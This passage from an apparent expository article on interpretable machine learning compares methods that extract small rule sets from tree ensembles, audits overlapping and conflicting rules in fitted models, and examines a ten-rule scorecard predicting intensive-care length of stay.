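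As a partial remedy, Behzadimanesh and colleagues propose restricting the coefficients to small whole numbers, such as −5 to 5, as in scoring systems that award points. When a rule uses logarithms, whole-number coefficients produce simple powers, so the restriction would still allow the body-mass index but exclude a power of 1.7. Doubling and rounding the coefficients in the California rule would give income + bedrooms − 2 × latitude − 2 × longitude. After the program found a new threshold, a reader could calculate this rule exactly. They did not test how much the restriction would reduce accuracy.

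## Benchmarks of small rule sets extracted from large ensembles

Rule extraction selects a few rules from a large, accurate tree ensemble. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example in which three models predict household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, which has about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables.

| Model | Rules | R² on test data |
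|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Boosted ensemble of 500 trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 | 0.50 |

Reading the ensemble would take almost 90 hours at ten seconds per rule. The ten extracted rules fit on a page and retain about nine tenths of the ensemble's R², while the single tree retains only half.

### From trees to candidate rules

Extraction began with Friedman and Popescu's RuleFit. They wanted an ensemble of rules but thought that searching directly for the best rule was generally infeasible with more than a few inputs. Fast tree-learning programs already existed, so they took their rules from trees.

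Every node of a tree except the root gives one candidate rule, made of the conditions on the path to that node. A tree with t end points therefore gives 2(t − 1) candidates. For example, a tree that splits the six houses from the earlier sections at 6 rooms, then splits the larger ones at 8, has three end points and gives four candidates: "at most 5", "at least 6", "at least 6 AND at most 7", and "at least 8". To vary the candidates, Friedman and Popescu grew each tree on a different random part of the data and drew its number of end points at random.

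RuleFit discards the trees' own predictions and fits new contributions to all K candidates by minimising

(sum over all cases of the loss) + λ(|a1| + ... + |aK|).

This penalty on the sum of absolute contributions is called the lasso. The squared penalty used in boosting hardly affects contributions close to zero, so it shrinks contributions but rarely removes them. The lasso penalty grows at the same rate however small the contribution, so it sets a contribution to exactly zero if the rule doesn't reduce the loss enough, and a larger λ leaves fewer rules.

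A larger λ also shrinks the contributions of the rules that remain, which is a problem for very small models. In the six-house example, suppose the loss is half the squared error and the only candidate rules are "at least 6" and "at least 8", whose gradient sums start at 4.5 and 3.5. A rule can enter the model only when its gradient sum exceeds λ, so "at least 6" enters when λ falls below 4.5. It remains the only rule until λ reaches 3, but by then its contribution has grown only to 1. Refitting this one-rule model without the penalty raises the contribution to its best value, 3, and reduces the total squared error from 12 to 6. Lowering λ further also lets the contribution grow, but then "at least 8" enters as well.

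### FIRE and the problem of similar rules

Liu and Mazumder (2023), in *FIRE*, identified another difficulty. In an ensemble of 500 shallow trees, many pairs of rules cover almost the same cases, and the lasso is poor at picking a few good rules from groups of near-duplicates. Their method, short for Fast Interpretable Rule Extraction, uses a penalty that levels off. For a weight w, it is

λ|w| − w²/(2γ) if |w| is at most λγ, and γλ²/2 otherwise.

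This penalty rises as steeply as the lasso penalty near zero, so it still removes weak rules. It stays constant for weights above λγ, so strong rules keep their full contributions. If "at least 6" is the only candidate rule for the six houses, with λ = 2.5 and γ = 1.1, the penalty stops rising at a weight of 2.75 and the rule keeps its full contribution of 3. The lasso with the same λ would shrink that contribution to 1.33.

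FIRE can also add a fusion penalty on the differences between the weights of neighbouring end points in the same tree. It then tends to keep or drop neighbours together, so the rules it keeps share conditions. Liu and Mazumder show two ways of choosing four rules from a tree that predicts California house prices. Counting only the first three conditions of each rule, a reader has to consider seven different conditions if the rules are scattered across the tree, but only three if they are neighbours.

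Liu and Mazumder tested FIRE on 25 datasets, extracting fewer than 15 rules, each with at most three conditions, from forests of 500 trees. FIRE's median reduction in test error was 46% compared with RuleFit and 18% compared with SIRUS. The comparison with RuleFit probably overstates how much better FIRE's choice of rules is, because they don't describe refitting RuleFit's shrunken contributions after selection. Refitting GLRM, another method in the test, reduced FIRE's median advantage over it from 42% to 24%.

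In a separate example, Liu and Mazumder predicted response rates to the US census. The full forest had a test error of 8.64%, and ten FIRE rules with a weak fusion penalty matched it. A stronger fusion penalty raised the error to 9.44%, but the ten rules then contained only 13 distinct conditions. Eleven RuleFit rules had 33 conditions and an error of 12.42%.

FIRE has two limitations that matter for small models. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that FIRE gives no direct control over the number of rules, so a user has to vary λ until the number is right. FIRE also keeps every rule at full length, so if the trees are seven splits deep, a typical extracted rule has seven conditions, even if the first two would be enough.

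### Limiting the number and length of rules together

The estimator of Liu and colleagues addresses both limitations. It can end a rule at any node, so a path through a deep tree can become a short rule. For each node i, the program chooses a switch z_i, which is 1 if a rule ends there and 0 otherwise, and a weight w_i. Let m_i(x) be the average outcome of the training cases at node i if case x reaches that node, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcomes y are measured from their overall average. The program minimises

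½ × sum over cases of (y − sum over nodes of w_i m_i(x))² + 1/(2γ) × sum over nodes of w_i²

subject to these constraints:

- **Selection:** (1 − z_i)w_i = 0, so only selected nodes can have a weight other than zero.
- **No nesting:** if node i has c_i nodes below it in its tree, the sum of their switches is at most c_i(1 − z_i). If a rule ends at node i, no other rule can end further down the same path.
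- **Budget:** the sum of a_i z_i over all nodes is at most K.

The user sets a_i, the amount that node i counts toward the limit K. If every a_i is 1, K is the maximum number of rules. If a_i is the node's depth, K limits the total number of conditions. Setting a_i to the number of different inputs on the node's path favours rules that use few inputs.

The tree for the six houses shows how the budget works when each rule counts as 1 toward it and the weights are not penalized.

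| Maximum rules | Model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | constant 2.5; at least 8: +3.5 | 7.25 |
| 2 | constant 2.5; at least 8: +3.5; at most 5: −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | the same, and 6 or 7 rooms: +0.5 | 0 |

If K limits the number of conditions instead, "at least 8" counts as two conditions because it is two splits deep. With K = 2, the program would select "at least 6" (+1.5) and "at most 5" (−1.5), which together have a squared error of 6.

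Boosting with refitting needed only two rules for an exact fit because it could lower the constant from 2.5 to 1. Here the constant is always the average outcome in the training data, which can require an extra rule but makes the numbers easier to read. For example, houses with at least 8 rooms are worth 3.5 more than average, and the rule contributes exactly 3.5.

The contributions are this simple only because the rules come from one tree and so don't overlap. Rules from different trees can overlap, and when they do, the program adjusts each rule's weight to account for the others. A rule with a weight of 1 contributes exactly the difference between its cases and the average. The further the weight is from 1, the less the contribution describes the rule's cases on their own. Knowing the weight would help someone reading a single rule, but Liu and colleagues show readers only the contribution,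 which is the weight multiplied by the node's average.

Choosing the best combination of nodes is a hard search problem. Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm chose 20 rules from 100 small trees in under two seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not found the best solution after three hours. For larger ensembles, they use an approximate algorithm that improves the selection one tree at a time. It can produce models of many sizes from an ensemble with 100,000 nodes in about five minutes but doesn't guarantee the best selection.

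They also prove a bound on the exact estimator's error. With n training cases, p inputs and trees of depth at most D, the error is at most a constant multiple of the error of the best possible selection, plus terms for the weight penalty and for noise. When K limits the number of rules, the main noise term is proportional to K × D × log(np)/n. When K limits the number of conditions, the factor D disappears, which favours limiting conditions if the trees are deep and short rules describe the data well. The best possible selection can use only rules from the ensemble, so the bound doesn't show whether a program could find better rules by searching the data directly.

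### The test on 25 datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on 25 datasets with numerical outcomes and 398 to 40,768 cases each. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they trained boosted ensembles with trees of depth 3, 5 and 7, then used the approximate algorithm to extract 10, 15, 20 or 25 rules. They compared the results with those of RuleFit, FIRE and two methods that select or shorten whole trees.

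Compared with FIRE, the best competitor, the new estimator raised R² by about 50% for trees of depth 7, 20% for depth 5 and 8% for depth 3. These are relative gains, so 8% could mean an increase from 0.50 to 0.54. The gains grow with depth because FIRE can't shorten its rules. A long rule covers few cases, so ten such rules leave most cases with only the constant or a single correction. But someone using FIRE to build a small model could start from shallow trees, as Liu and Mazumder did in 2023, so the 8% gain is the most relevant to them.

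With ten rules, the median loss of R² compared with the full ensemble was about 10%, close to the 9% in the income example. With 25 rules it was about 5%. A ten-rule model of length of stay in intensive care lost even less, with an R² of 0.31 against 0.32 for the ensemble.

The same relative loss in R² from extracting a small rule set is more serious when the ensemble predicts well. If R² falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the unexplained share of the variation rises only from 70% to 73%. If R² falls from 0.90 to 0.81, the unexplained share almost doubles, from 10% to 19%.

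Keeping almost all the accuracy takes many more rules. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compressed ensembles of about 100,000 nodes and looked for the smallest model whose R² was within a set margin of the original's. With a margin of 1%, the median model was 190 times smaller than its ensemble and lost 0.8% of R². That still leaves roughly 500 nodes, and Liu and colleagues write that they don't intend such models to be interpretable.

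### Extraction or direct learning?

Behzadimanesh and colleagues write that extracting rules from a large ensemble usually gives worse results than learning rules directly, because the initial collection of rules is suboptimal. Liu and colleagues, however, report that their extracted rules consistently predict better than small models learned directly.

Both positions are plausible in theory. Boosting can build any rule that suits the data, but it fixes the rules one at a time. In extraction, all the candidate rules can be compared with each other before any are selected, but they come from a tree program that built them for another purpose, and many only correct small errors left by hundreds of earlier trees. The experiments don't show which disadvantage is greater, because each group left out the other's strongest method.

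| | Behzadimanesh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 14, half with numerical outcomes | 25, all with numerical outcomes |
| Training cases | at most 3,000 | up to about 32,600 |
| Limit on model size | complexity of 100 | 30 rules |
| Extraction from trees | RuleFit with oblique trees | the new estimator, FIRE, RuleFit |
| Direct learning | ordinary and oblique rule boosting, EBM, neural rule ensembles | sums of small trees |

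In the 14-dataset benchmark, the only method that extracted rules from a tree ensemble was a version of RuleFit that started from just 40 oblique trees. Averaged over all model sizes, it had a lower test risk than ordinary rule boosting on nine datasets and a higher one on four, but only RuleFit could use weighted sums in that comparison. Oblique boosting, which can also use them, did better than RuleFit on nine datasets and worse on two. This fairer comparison supports learning rules directly, while the first shows no general advantage for it. The benchmark doesn't test extraction from ordinary trees.

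Behzadimanesh and colleagues also cite earlier experiments from their group, including those of Yang and colleagues, but these predate the 2025 estimator.

One of the extracted models that Behzadimanesh and colleagues print suggests that RuleFit produces models that are more complex than necessary. The model predicts California house prices with five rules, and four of them form two pairs of opposites. In one pair, a rule adds 0.26 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold, and the other subtracts 0.26 if it doesn't. A single rule that adds 0.52, with the constant lowered by 0.26, would have the same effect. Merging both pairs this way would cut the model's complexity from 32 to 19. The oblique boosting model for the same data has a complexity of 15, so most of the gap between the two models comes from the redundant rules.

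RuleFit doesn't avoid such pairs, because the lasso penalizes two contributions of 0.26 as much as one of 0.52. Behzadimanesh and colleagues then refit the contributions with a squared penalty, which favours splitting the effect between two rules. A simple clean-up step might therefore make extraction more competitive in their benchmark, though we can't tell by how much from one printed model.

Liu and colleagues' case against direct learning also depends on their choice of competitors. They compared their estimator with FIGS, which builds a sum of small trees step by step; Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, which also adds up trees; and distillation trees, which are trained to imitate a large ensemble's predictions and so aren't fully direct. Their estimator generally had a higher R² at every size from 5 to 30 rules. They think this is probably because rule sets are more flexible than small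 collections of whole trees. Boosted rules are just as flexible, but Liu and colleagues neither tested nor cited rule boosting.

The closest comparison is between FIRE and GLRM, which learns additive rules directly, in the 2023 test of FIRE. GLRM uses column generation, an optimisation technique that resembles boosting with refitting because it repeatedly searches for a new rule to improve the current model. FIRE's median test error was 24% lower than GLRM's, even after GLRM refitted its contributions. This is some evidence for extraction, but GLRM is not one of the boosting methods that Behzadimanesh and colleagues recommend, and they tested neither FIRE nor the 2025 estimator.

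The published results are also hard to combine, because the groups measure the size of a rule set differently. By Behzadimanesh and colleagues' count, ten ordinary three-condition rules have a complexity of 70, and 25 such rules have 175, well above their limit. Both collections include California housing, but one group trained on at most 3,000 of its cases and the other on about 16,500. A higher R² for the extracted rules on these data could simply come from the larger training set.

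## Audits of overlapping and conflicting rules in fitted ensembles

The house and car-price examples showed that overlapping rules can mislead someone who reads them one at a time. Krishnamoorthy looked for the same problem in models fitted to five datasets with RuleFit, SIRUS and FIGS, which adds up small trees.

### Opposite signs, nested thresholds and many active rules

The clearest conflict comes from a RuleFit model that sorts 200 crabs into two classes. Two of its rules are almost the same:

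| Contribution | Conditions | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1.23 | index at most 23.5 AND frontal lobe at most 17.3 AND body depth at most 11.45 | 38 |
| +0.17 | index at most 26 AND frontal lobe at most 17.75 AND body depth at most 11.3 | 38 |

Both rules apply to 36 of the training cases, and together they lower those crabs' scores by 1.06. The second rule's +0.17 makes sense only as a small correction to the other rule. Anyone who read the second rule alone would conclude that it describes crabs with higher scores, when the pair lowers the score for all but two of them.

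Nested thresholds cause a milder problem. In the same model, a narrow rule contributes −0.87 if the index is at most 23.5 and the frontal lobe at most 17.1, and a broad rule contributes −0.11 if they are at most 24.5 and 18.05. Every crab that meets the narrow rule also meets the broad one, and about 95% of the training crabs that meet the broad rule also meet the narrow one. For crabs that meet both, the two rules lower the score by 0.98, about nine times the broad rule's contribution alone. The model has seven rules on these two inputs, with ten nested pairs among them, so no single threshold marks where the prediction changes.

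The number of active rules matters even when none of them conflict, because with 20 active rules, the other 19 can easily outweigh any one of them. The average number of active RuleFit rules per test case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2 across datasets, and the maximum was 35, for a test case describing a crab.

FIGS and SIRUS had similar problems. On hepatitis data, one FIGS tree adds 0.192 for patients with bilirubin of at most 13.5 and albumin of at most 28.5. Another subtracts 0.022 for patients with the same albumin limit but bilirubin of at most 16.5. The first group contains 87 training patients and the second contains 91. Both adjustments apply to all 87 patients in the first group. The FIGS models had between one and 18 trees, and every tree in a model contributes to every prediction.

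Krishnamoorthy split each dataset into training and test cases only once, and gives examples of conflict without counting how often it occurs. The audit therefore shows that these patterns exist, but not how common they are. Krishnamoorthy, who also developed a competing method, notes that rules with shared variables can still describe distinct effects. The three audited methods do not include rule boosting with refitting, which produced the Iris table.

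### Overlap in boosted rules

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) trained BOOMER, a boosted rule learner, with at most 100 rules per model and one label per task. For every pair of rules with different outputs, they used a solver to check whether any possible case could satisfy both. On average, such a case existed for 99% of these pairs, compared with 50% for rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit.

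The figure is high partly because the BOOMER rules are short, with just under two conditions on average. Two rules can exclude each other only if they set incompatible limits on the same input, so a rule about age and a rule about blood pressure can always fire together.

The 99% counts every pair of rules that could fire together and differ in output, even if no case in the data satisfies both. It therefore doesn't mean that almost all boosted rules conflict in practice. In the six-house example, "at least 6" (+2) and "at least 8" (+3) would be such a pair, although both raise the prediction.

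The figure matters because of a result that Siala and colleagues prove for unordered rule sets. If a rule fires and no rule with a different output can fire alongside it, the inputs in its conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction. A person can then read off an explanation without any computation. If the rule also has no redundant conditions, the explanation has no unnecessary inputs. Explanations can almost never be read off boosted ensembles this way, which Siala and colleagues say is to be expected because boosting uses overlap to improve accuracy.

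*RCProb* (2026) shows the same trade-off in rules extracted from tree ensembles. Averaging the probabilities of several overlapping rules, instead of using a single rule, reduced the logistic loss even when the set of rules stayed the same, but a reader could no longer attribute the final probability to one rule.

### Using each variable in only one tree

Krishnamoorthy's own method prevents trees from reusing one another's variables. It first builds a list of candidate inputs: the original variables, patterns that combine conditions on up to two variables, and arithmetic combinations such as products and differences. It then grows up to ten small trees by boosting. Once a tree has used a variable, later trees can't use it or anything derived from it. The program then discards the leaves' contributions from boosting and fits a single logistic regression with a lasso penalty. This regression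 includes all the trees' leaves, plus the candidate inputs that no tree used as direct terms.

Each case reaches one end point per tree, so the ten-tree limit means that at most ten tree rules are active for any case. Two trees can't have competing thresholds for the same variable, so the nested and near-duplicate tree rules found in the crab model can't occur.

The table compares the method with XGBoost, the EBM and RuleFit on twelve datasets. Each cell gives the AUC, then the model inspection units, both averaged over 15 splits.

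| Dataset | Krishnamoorthy | XGBoost | EBM | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 0.768 / 10 | 0.772 / 760 | 0.806 / 159 | 0.730 / 59 |
| Postoperative | 0.432 / 16 | 0.440 / 211 | 0.407 / 33 | 0.443 / 98 |
| Appendicitis | 0.797 / 20 | 0.806 / 660 | 0.847 / 657 | 0.774 / 75 |
| Corral | 1.000 / 18 | 1.000 / 1,600 | 1.000 / 32 | 1.000 / 51 |
| Crabs | 0.974 / 39 | 0.976 / 1,894 | 0.983 / 1,033 | 0.997 / 55 |
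| Hepatitis | 0.790 / 40 | 0.793 / 600 | 0.848 / 368 | 0.793 / 80 |
| Biomed | 0.927 / 35 | 0.945 / 1,624 | 0.980 / 1,110 | 0.953 / 106 |
| Haberman | 0.669 / 36 | 0.687 / 775 | 0.697 / 165 | 0.667 / 71 |
| Heart (Cleveland) | 0.903 / 75 | 0.906 / 1,247 | 0.915 / 370 | 0.898 / 64 |
| Heart (South Africa) | 0.728 / 91 | 0.748 / 820 | 0.767 / 1,492 | 0.743 / 62 |
| Breast cancer | 0.987 / 46 | 0.993 / 1,478 | 0.996 / 12,593 | 0.991 / 63 |
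| Seizures | 0.990 / 442 | 0.995 / 9,608 | 0.991 / 145,155 | 0.987 / 152 |
| Mean | 0.830 / 72 | 0.838 / 1,773 | 0.853 / 13,597 | 0.831 / 78 |

The new model always needs fewer inspection units than XGBoost and the EBM, but it is significantly less accurate than both. It never beats XGBoost on AUC, and it beats the EBM only on the postoperative data, where every method does worse than guessing. The AUC gap to XGBoost is usually small, with a median of 0.006. The median gap to the EBM is 0.020, and the gap reaches 0.058 on the hepatitis data.

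The new method is about as accurate as RuleFit, with five wins, one tie and six losses. RuleFit needs fewer inspection units on both heart datasets and the seizure data. The main argument for the new method over RuleFit is therefore how its rules relate to each other.

Recalculating all the contributions together seems to help, as refitting did for some boosting methods. When Krishnamoorthy kept the values from the boosting stage instead, mean AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.809 and the average model grew from 72 to 120 inspection units. The AUC difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

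Readers can't always take the trees' contributions independently, although Krishnamoorthy writes that they can. The trees share no variables, but every case passes through all of them. If one tree used a tumour's radius and another its perimeter, their rules could cover nearly the same patients with opposite signs. A filter that removes redundant candidates makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

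The default models contain about 12 direct terms on average, and these terms can also reuse variables. A strict version forbids this reuse and leaves only one or two direct terms per model. It reduces mean size from 72 to 61 units but lowers mean AUC from 0.830 to 0.813.

Some of the conditions are hard to read, too. One rule for the Cleveland heart data multiplies a patient's resting blood pressure by a numerical code for a heart scan result and requires the product to be above 315. This counts as a single condition, but the product has no medical meaning. Without derived inputs such as this one, mean AUC was 0.805, so part of the method's accuracy seems to depend on them.

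### Penalising active rules during training

Kanamori's LIRE addresses the number of active rules. Like RuleFit, it starts from rules taken from a tree ensemble, but it chooses their contributions by minimising

loss + γ × (number of rules) + λ × (average share of the model's rules that are active).

The program starts from an existing solution, such as RuleFit's. It repeatedly tries to remove a rule or swap it for another, then recalculates the remaining contributions. Training on the census data took 149 seconds, compared with 10 for RuleFit.

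The last term measures the share of rules that are active, so adding a narrow rule can reduce it. In the six-house model with two rules, an average of 0.67 rules are active, or a third of the total. Adding a rule that covers one house raises the average to 0.83 but lowers the share to 28%. The term improves even though the reader has more to add up. The second term, which penalises every added rule, has to prevent this.

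Kanamori compared LIRE with RuleFit and GLRM on five datasets, and LIRE had fewer active rules per prediction on all five. Kanamori describes its accuracy as comparable, but statistical tests in the appendix show that LIRE had significantly lower accuracy and AUC than RuleFit in ten-fold cross-validation on the census data, a credit dataset and a dataset on reoffending. In the pair of census models that Kanamori prints, however, LIRE is more accurate, at 84.2% compared with 83.0% for RuleFit.

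When fewer rules are active, fewer contributions can cancel each other. But a full explanation may also depend on rules that did not fire, as in the example of the divorced service worker.

### Keeping rules that recur

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) aims for stability by selecting rules according to how often they recur in a random forest. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the data and can split a numerical input only at nine thresholds, which divide the cases into ten equal groups. Without this restriction, thresholds from different trees would rarely match exactly. The program keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees, then drops any that more frequent rules make redundant.

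SIRUS averages the rules' outputs instead of fitting weights to them. Each rule has two outputs, which are the observed rates in the training data for cases that meet its conditions and for cases that don't. SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers. The last column shows the values for a woman in first class who paid more than £10.50 and travelled without parents or children.

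| Conditions | Survival if met | Survival if not met | This passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 19% | 74% | 74% |
| first or second class | 56% | 24% | 56% |
| first or second class AND female | 95% | 25% | 95% |
| fare below £10.50 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| no parents or children aboard | 35% | 51% | 35% |
| second or third class AND male | 14% | 64% | 64% |
| male | 16% | 72% | 72% |

(The last rule probably lost a condition in printing, since its rates differ from those of the first. A woman fails it either way.)

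Every line is a fact about the passengers that a person can read without the others. This makes each rule easier to trust on its own than a boosted rule, whose contribution changes when the program adds another rule. But the model's prediction for this woman is the average of the last column, 64%, although 95% of the women in first and second class survived. No passenger can get a prediction above 66%. The model ranks passengers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.87 for a random forest, but its probabilities are not nearly extreme enough.

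SIRUS was more stable than RuleFit on all 19 datasets. Two SIRUS models from the same cross-validation shared 73% of their rules on average, compared with 32% for RuleFit. SIRUS also used fewer rules, averaging 16 compared with 23 for RuleFit. RuleFit had the higher AUC on 13 datasets and SIRUS on four, and their average AUCs were about 0.89 and 0.87, respectively. The stability test was fairly lenient, since any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their cases.

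SIRUS did especially well on data from a semiconductor factory, with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 products. Its six rules reached an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the random forest's 0.71. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* extends the method to numerical outcomes and reports similar advantages in length and stability.

Bénard and colleagues also tried fitting weights to the selected rules with a logistic regression, but this hardly improved accuracy and could make the models much less stable. They prove that with enough data, SIRUS almost always returns the same rules from different samples, as long as no rule's long-run frequency falls exactly on the cut-off.

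### Merging similar rules

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and produces a shorter description of it. An algorithm finds the two most similar rules with the same or nearly the same output, then replaces them with the narrowest rule that covers both. The merged rule may also cover other original rules, including some with different outputs. Its coherence coefficient is the share of covered rules that agree with it. If it covers four that agree and one that doesn't, the coefficient is 0.8. The user sets a minimum, and the algorithm rejects any merged rule below it.

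With a minimum of 0.6, merging reduced the rules of a decision tree for fetal heart recordings from 109 with 818 conditions to 54 with 342 conditions. Only 21 of the 54 were merged rules; the algorithm could not combine the others. The original model still makes the predictions, so merging does not reduce their accuracy, but the description can be wrong about some cases.

A high coherence coefficient can be misleading for additive ensembles because it compares rules one at a time and does not account for their sum. Suppose the algorithm merges "at least 6" (+2) and "at least 8" (+3) from the six-house model, treating outputs that differ by no more than 1 as similar. The merged rule is "at least 6: between +2 and +3". Both original rules agree with it, so its coherence is a perfect 1. But the eight-room house satisfies both original rules and receives +5, which is outside the merged rule's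 range.

### Different rules for the same patients

Even a rule with no conflicts may be only one of several ways to describe the same cases. Krishnamoorthy tested this by removing one variable at a time and refitting the model on the same training data. Screening the results left five alternative models each for the breast cancer and Cleveland heart data, none of which lost more than 0.01 of AUC on the test cases.

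The table compares rules from the original and alternative models. The last column gives the number of cases that both rules cover, as a share of those that at least one covers.

| Variable removed | Original rule | Alternative rule | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetry | perimeter at most 105.95 AND concave points at most 0.135 AND radius error at most 0.596: −2.52 | area error at most 44.13 replaces the limit on radius error: −2.45 | 100% |
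| perimeter | the same rule: −2.52 | radius at most 16.805 AND four other conditions: −2.77 | 86% |
| fasting blood sugar | chest-pain code minus ST depression at most −0.7 AND heart-scan code above 2.5: −1.90 | blood pressure × heart-scan code above 315 replaces the last condition: −1.93 | 94% |
| angina during exercise | a rule with four conditions: +0.17 | a simpler version of one condition: +0.46 | 100% |

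Some of these substitutions are easy to explain. A circle with a perimeter of 105.95 has a radius of about 16.9, close to the new limit of 16.805, so the two conditions describe nearly the same tumours. In the heart rule, a patient with a scan code of 3 passes the new condition whenever their blood pressure is above 105. Most patients probably have blood pressure above that level, so the product condition is nearly the same as the old one.

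Three of the four original rules changed even though they didn't contain the removed variable. When symmetry was removed, for example, the program chose area error instead of radius error, but the rule still selected exactly the same patients. In the last row, the patients are again identical, but the contribution rises from +0.17 to +0.46 because it depends on the rest of the model. These contributions multiply the odds by 1.19 and 1.58, respectively. A doctor who wanted to know the effect of belonging to this group would have no way to choose between them.

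Fitting models to new samples also produced different rules for similar groups of cases. Across the 15 splits of the breast cancer data, Krishnamoorthy found 733 pairs of rules from different models that had the same sign and shared at least 75% of their cases. For the Cleveland heart data, the most common combination of variables appeared in only four of the 15 models. The broader medical themes were much more stable, since every heart model used variables from at least two of three categories: response to exercise, anatomy and symptoms, and general risk.

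A reader can therefore be more confident in the group of patients than in the variables that describe it. The breast cancer rule is evidence that tumours with a small perimeter and few concave points differ from others in these data, but not that radius error matters and area error doesn't. This matters when deciding what to measure, or when using the model at another hospital where radius error and area error are less closely related.

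Stability doesn't fully solve this problem. A method can return the same rule from every sample because it always selects the same one of two interchangeable variables. SIRUS can also miss a strong pattern. If some trees use radius and others use perimeter, each version of the rule recurs less often, and both may fall below the cut-off.

A rule can predict well without describing anything in the world. In the crab data, "index" is a serial number that counts from 1 to 50 within each of four groups, where the crabs are listed roughly by size. Combining it with a body measurement helps identify a crab's group. The RuleFit rules that use "index" are short and work well on this table, but they would be useless for a newly caught crab, which has no serial number.

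## A case report on ten rules for length of stay in intensive care

Liu and colleagues also applied their extraction method to hospital records and published all ten resulting rules with their interpretation of each. The task was to use information about the first 24 hours to predict how long a patient would stay in intensive care. The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

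The data cover 21,023 admissions of adults aged 18 to 65, with 217 variables for each, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. Liu and colleagues trained their models on a random 70% of the admissions and tested them on the rest.

| Model | R² on test data |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with a lasso penalty | 0.19 |
| One decision tree | 0.21 |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth 3 | 0.32 |
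| Ten extracted rules | 0.31 |

The boosted trees have up to 8,000 paths in total, so the ten rules are a very large simplification, and they lose almost no accuracy. Liu and colleagues chose ten because accuracy in cross-validation stopped improving at about that number.

None of the models predicts length of stay well, however. With an R² of 0.31, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 83% of the error from predicting the average stay for everyone. The figure is 82% for the boosted trees and 89% for the single tree.

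### The scorecard

Liu and colleagues present the rules as a scorecard. The prediction is the average stay in the training data plus the contributions of all active rules. The table gives their variable names in plain words.

| Contribution (days) | Conditions |
|---|---|
| +2.93 | on a ventilator AND at least 9 diagnoses AND at least 10 tidal-volume readings |
| +2.35 | on a ventilator AND not first admitted to the cardiac surgery unit AND no non-invasive ventilation |
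| +3.05 | on a ventilator AND at least 17 diagnoses AND no pressure-support mode |
| −1.82 | highest plateau pressure at most 23.35 |
| +1.65 | on a ventilator AND more than 20.85 breaths a minute on average AND no metastatic cancer |
| +1.65 | cerebrovascular disease, such as a stroke |
| +1.86 | at least 22 diagnoses |
| +2.11 | highest plateau pressure above 29.05 AND lowest bicarbonate above 11.5 |
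| −0.85 | at most 7 diagnoses |
| −0.97 | standard deviation of tidal volume above 170.29 ml |

"On a ventilator" means a machine moved air through a tube in the patient's windpipe; non-invasive ventilation uses a mask instead. Tidal volume is the amount of air in one breath, and plateau pressure is the pressure in the lungs when the machine briefly holds a breath. In pressure-support mode, the patient starts each breath and the machine assists. Very low bicarbonate is a sign that the blood has become too acidic.

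The scorecard has 19 conditions on 12 of the 217 variables, and anyone with the patient's chart could work through it in a few minutes. But Liu and colleagues don't report the average stay, so a reader can calculate only how far a prediction is above or below it.

The case report compares the scorecard to existing scoring systems such as APACHE II, which rates how ill an intensive-care patient is. APACHE II also adds up points, but with few exceptions each measurement affects only its own line. A high temperature, for example, adds points only for temperature. On the ten-rule scorecard, four rules mention the ventilator and four mention the number of diagnoses, so one fact can change several lines.

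### An invented patient

Take an invented patient who is on a ventilator, has 18 diagnoses and has 10 tidal-volume readings. The patient has had no non-invasive ventilation, is not in the cardiac surgery unit and is not in pressure-support mode. The plateau pressure is 20, the breathing rate is 22 and there is no metastatic cancer. Five rules fire, and the prediction differs from the average stay by

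2.93 + 2.35 + 3.05 + 1.65 − 1.82 = 8.16 days.

Each of the five lines is correct and easy to read, but none shows how much the prediction depends on the ventilator. All four rules that add days require a ventilator, so changing that one entry on the scorecard removes 9.98 days and leaves the prediction 1.82 days below average. Someone who read only the rule about the cardiac surgery unit would estimate the effect at 2.35 days.

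The change is also hard to imagine in a real patient. Plateau pressure is measured on a ventilator, so a patient who never had one would normally have no value for it, and the scorecard doesn't show what to enter in that case. If the program filled the gaps with zero or another low number, the rule for plateau pressures up to 23.35 would apply to every patient without a ventilator. Its −1.82 would then partly reflect not having a ventilator, although Liu and colleagues read it as a rule about gentler ventilator settings.

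The effect of the number of diagnoses is similarly spread across four rules. The next table adds them up for patients who aren't in pressure-support mode. Those on a ventilator have at least 10 tidal-volume readings.

| Diagnoses | Without a ventilator | On a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| up to 7 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 16 | 0 | +2.93 |
| 17 to 21 | 0 | +5.98 |
| 22 or more | +1.86 | +7.84 |

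Going from 16 to 22 diagnoses adds 1.86 days for patients not on a ventilator and 4.91 days for patients on one. This is an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on another. Friedman and Popescu warn that readers can't identify interactions from single rules, because several rules on the same inputs may cancel them out. If one rule added a day for ventilated patients with a stroke and another added a day for ventilated patients without one, both rules would include stroke as an input, but together they would add a day for every ventilated patient. On this scorecard the rules reinforce each other, but a reader has to add them up to see this.

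Some rules can be interpreted on their own. Cerebrovascular disease appears in only one rule, so it adds 1.65 days to the prediction regardless of the patient's other characteristics.

### Ranking the rules

Liu and colleagues list the rules in order of importance, using a formula from Friedman and Popescu:

importance = |contribution| × √(s(1 − s)),

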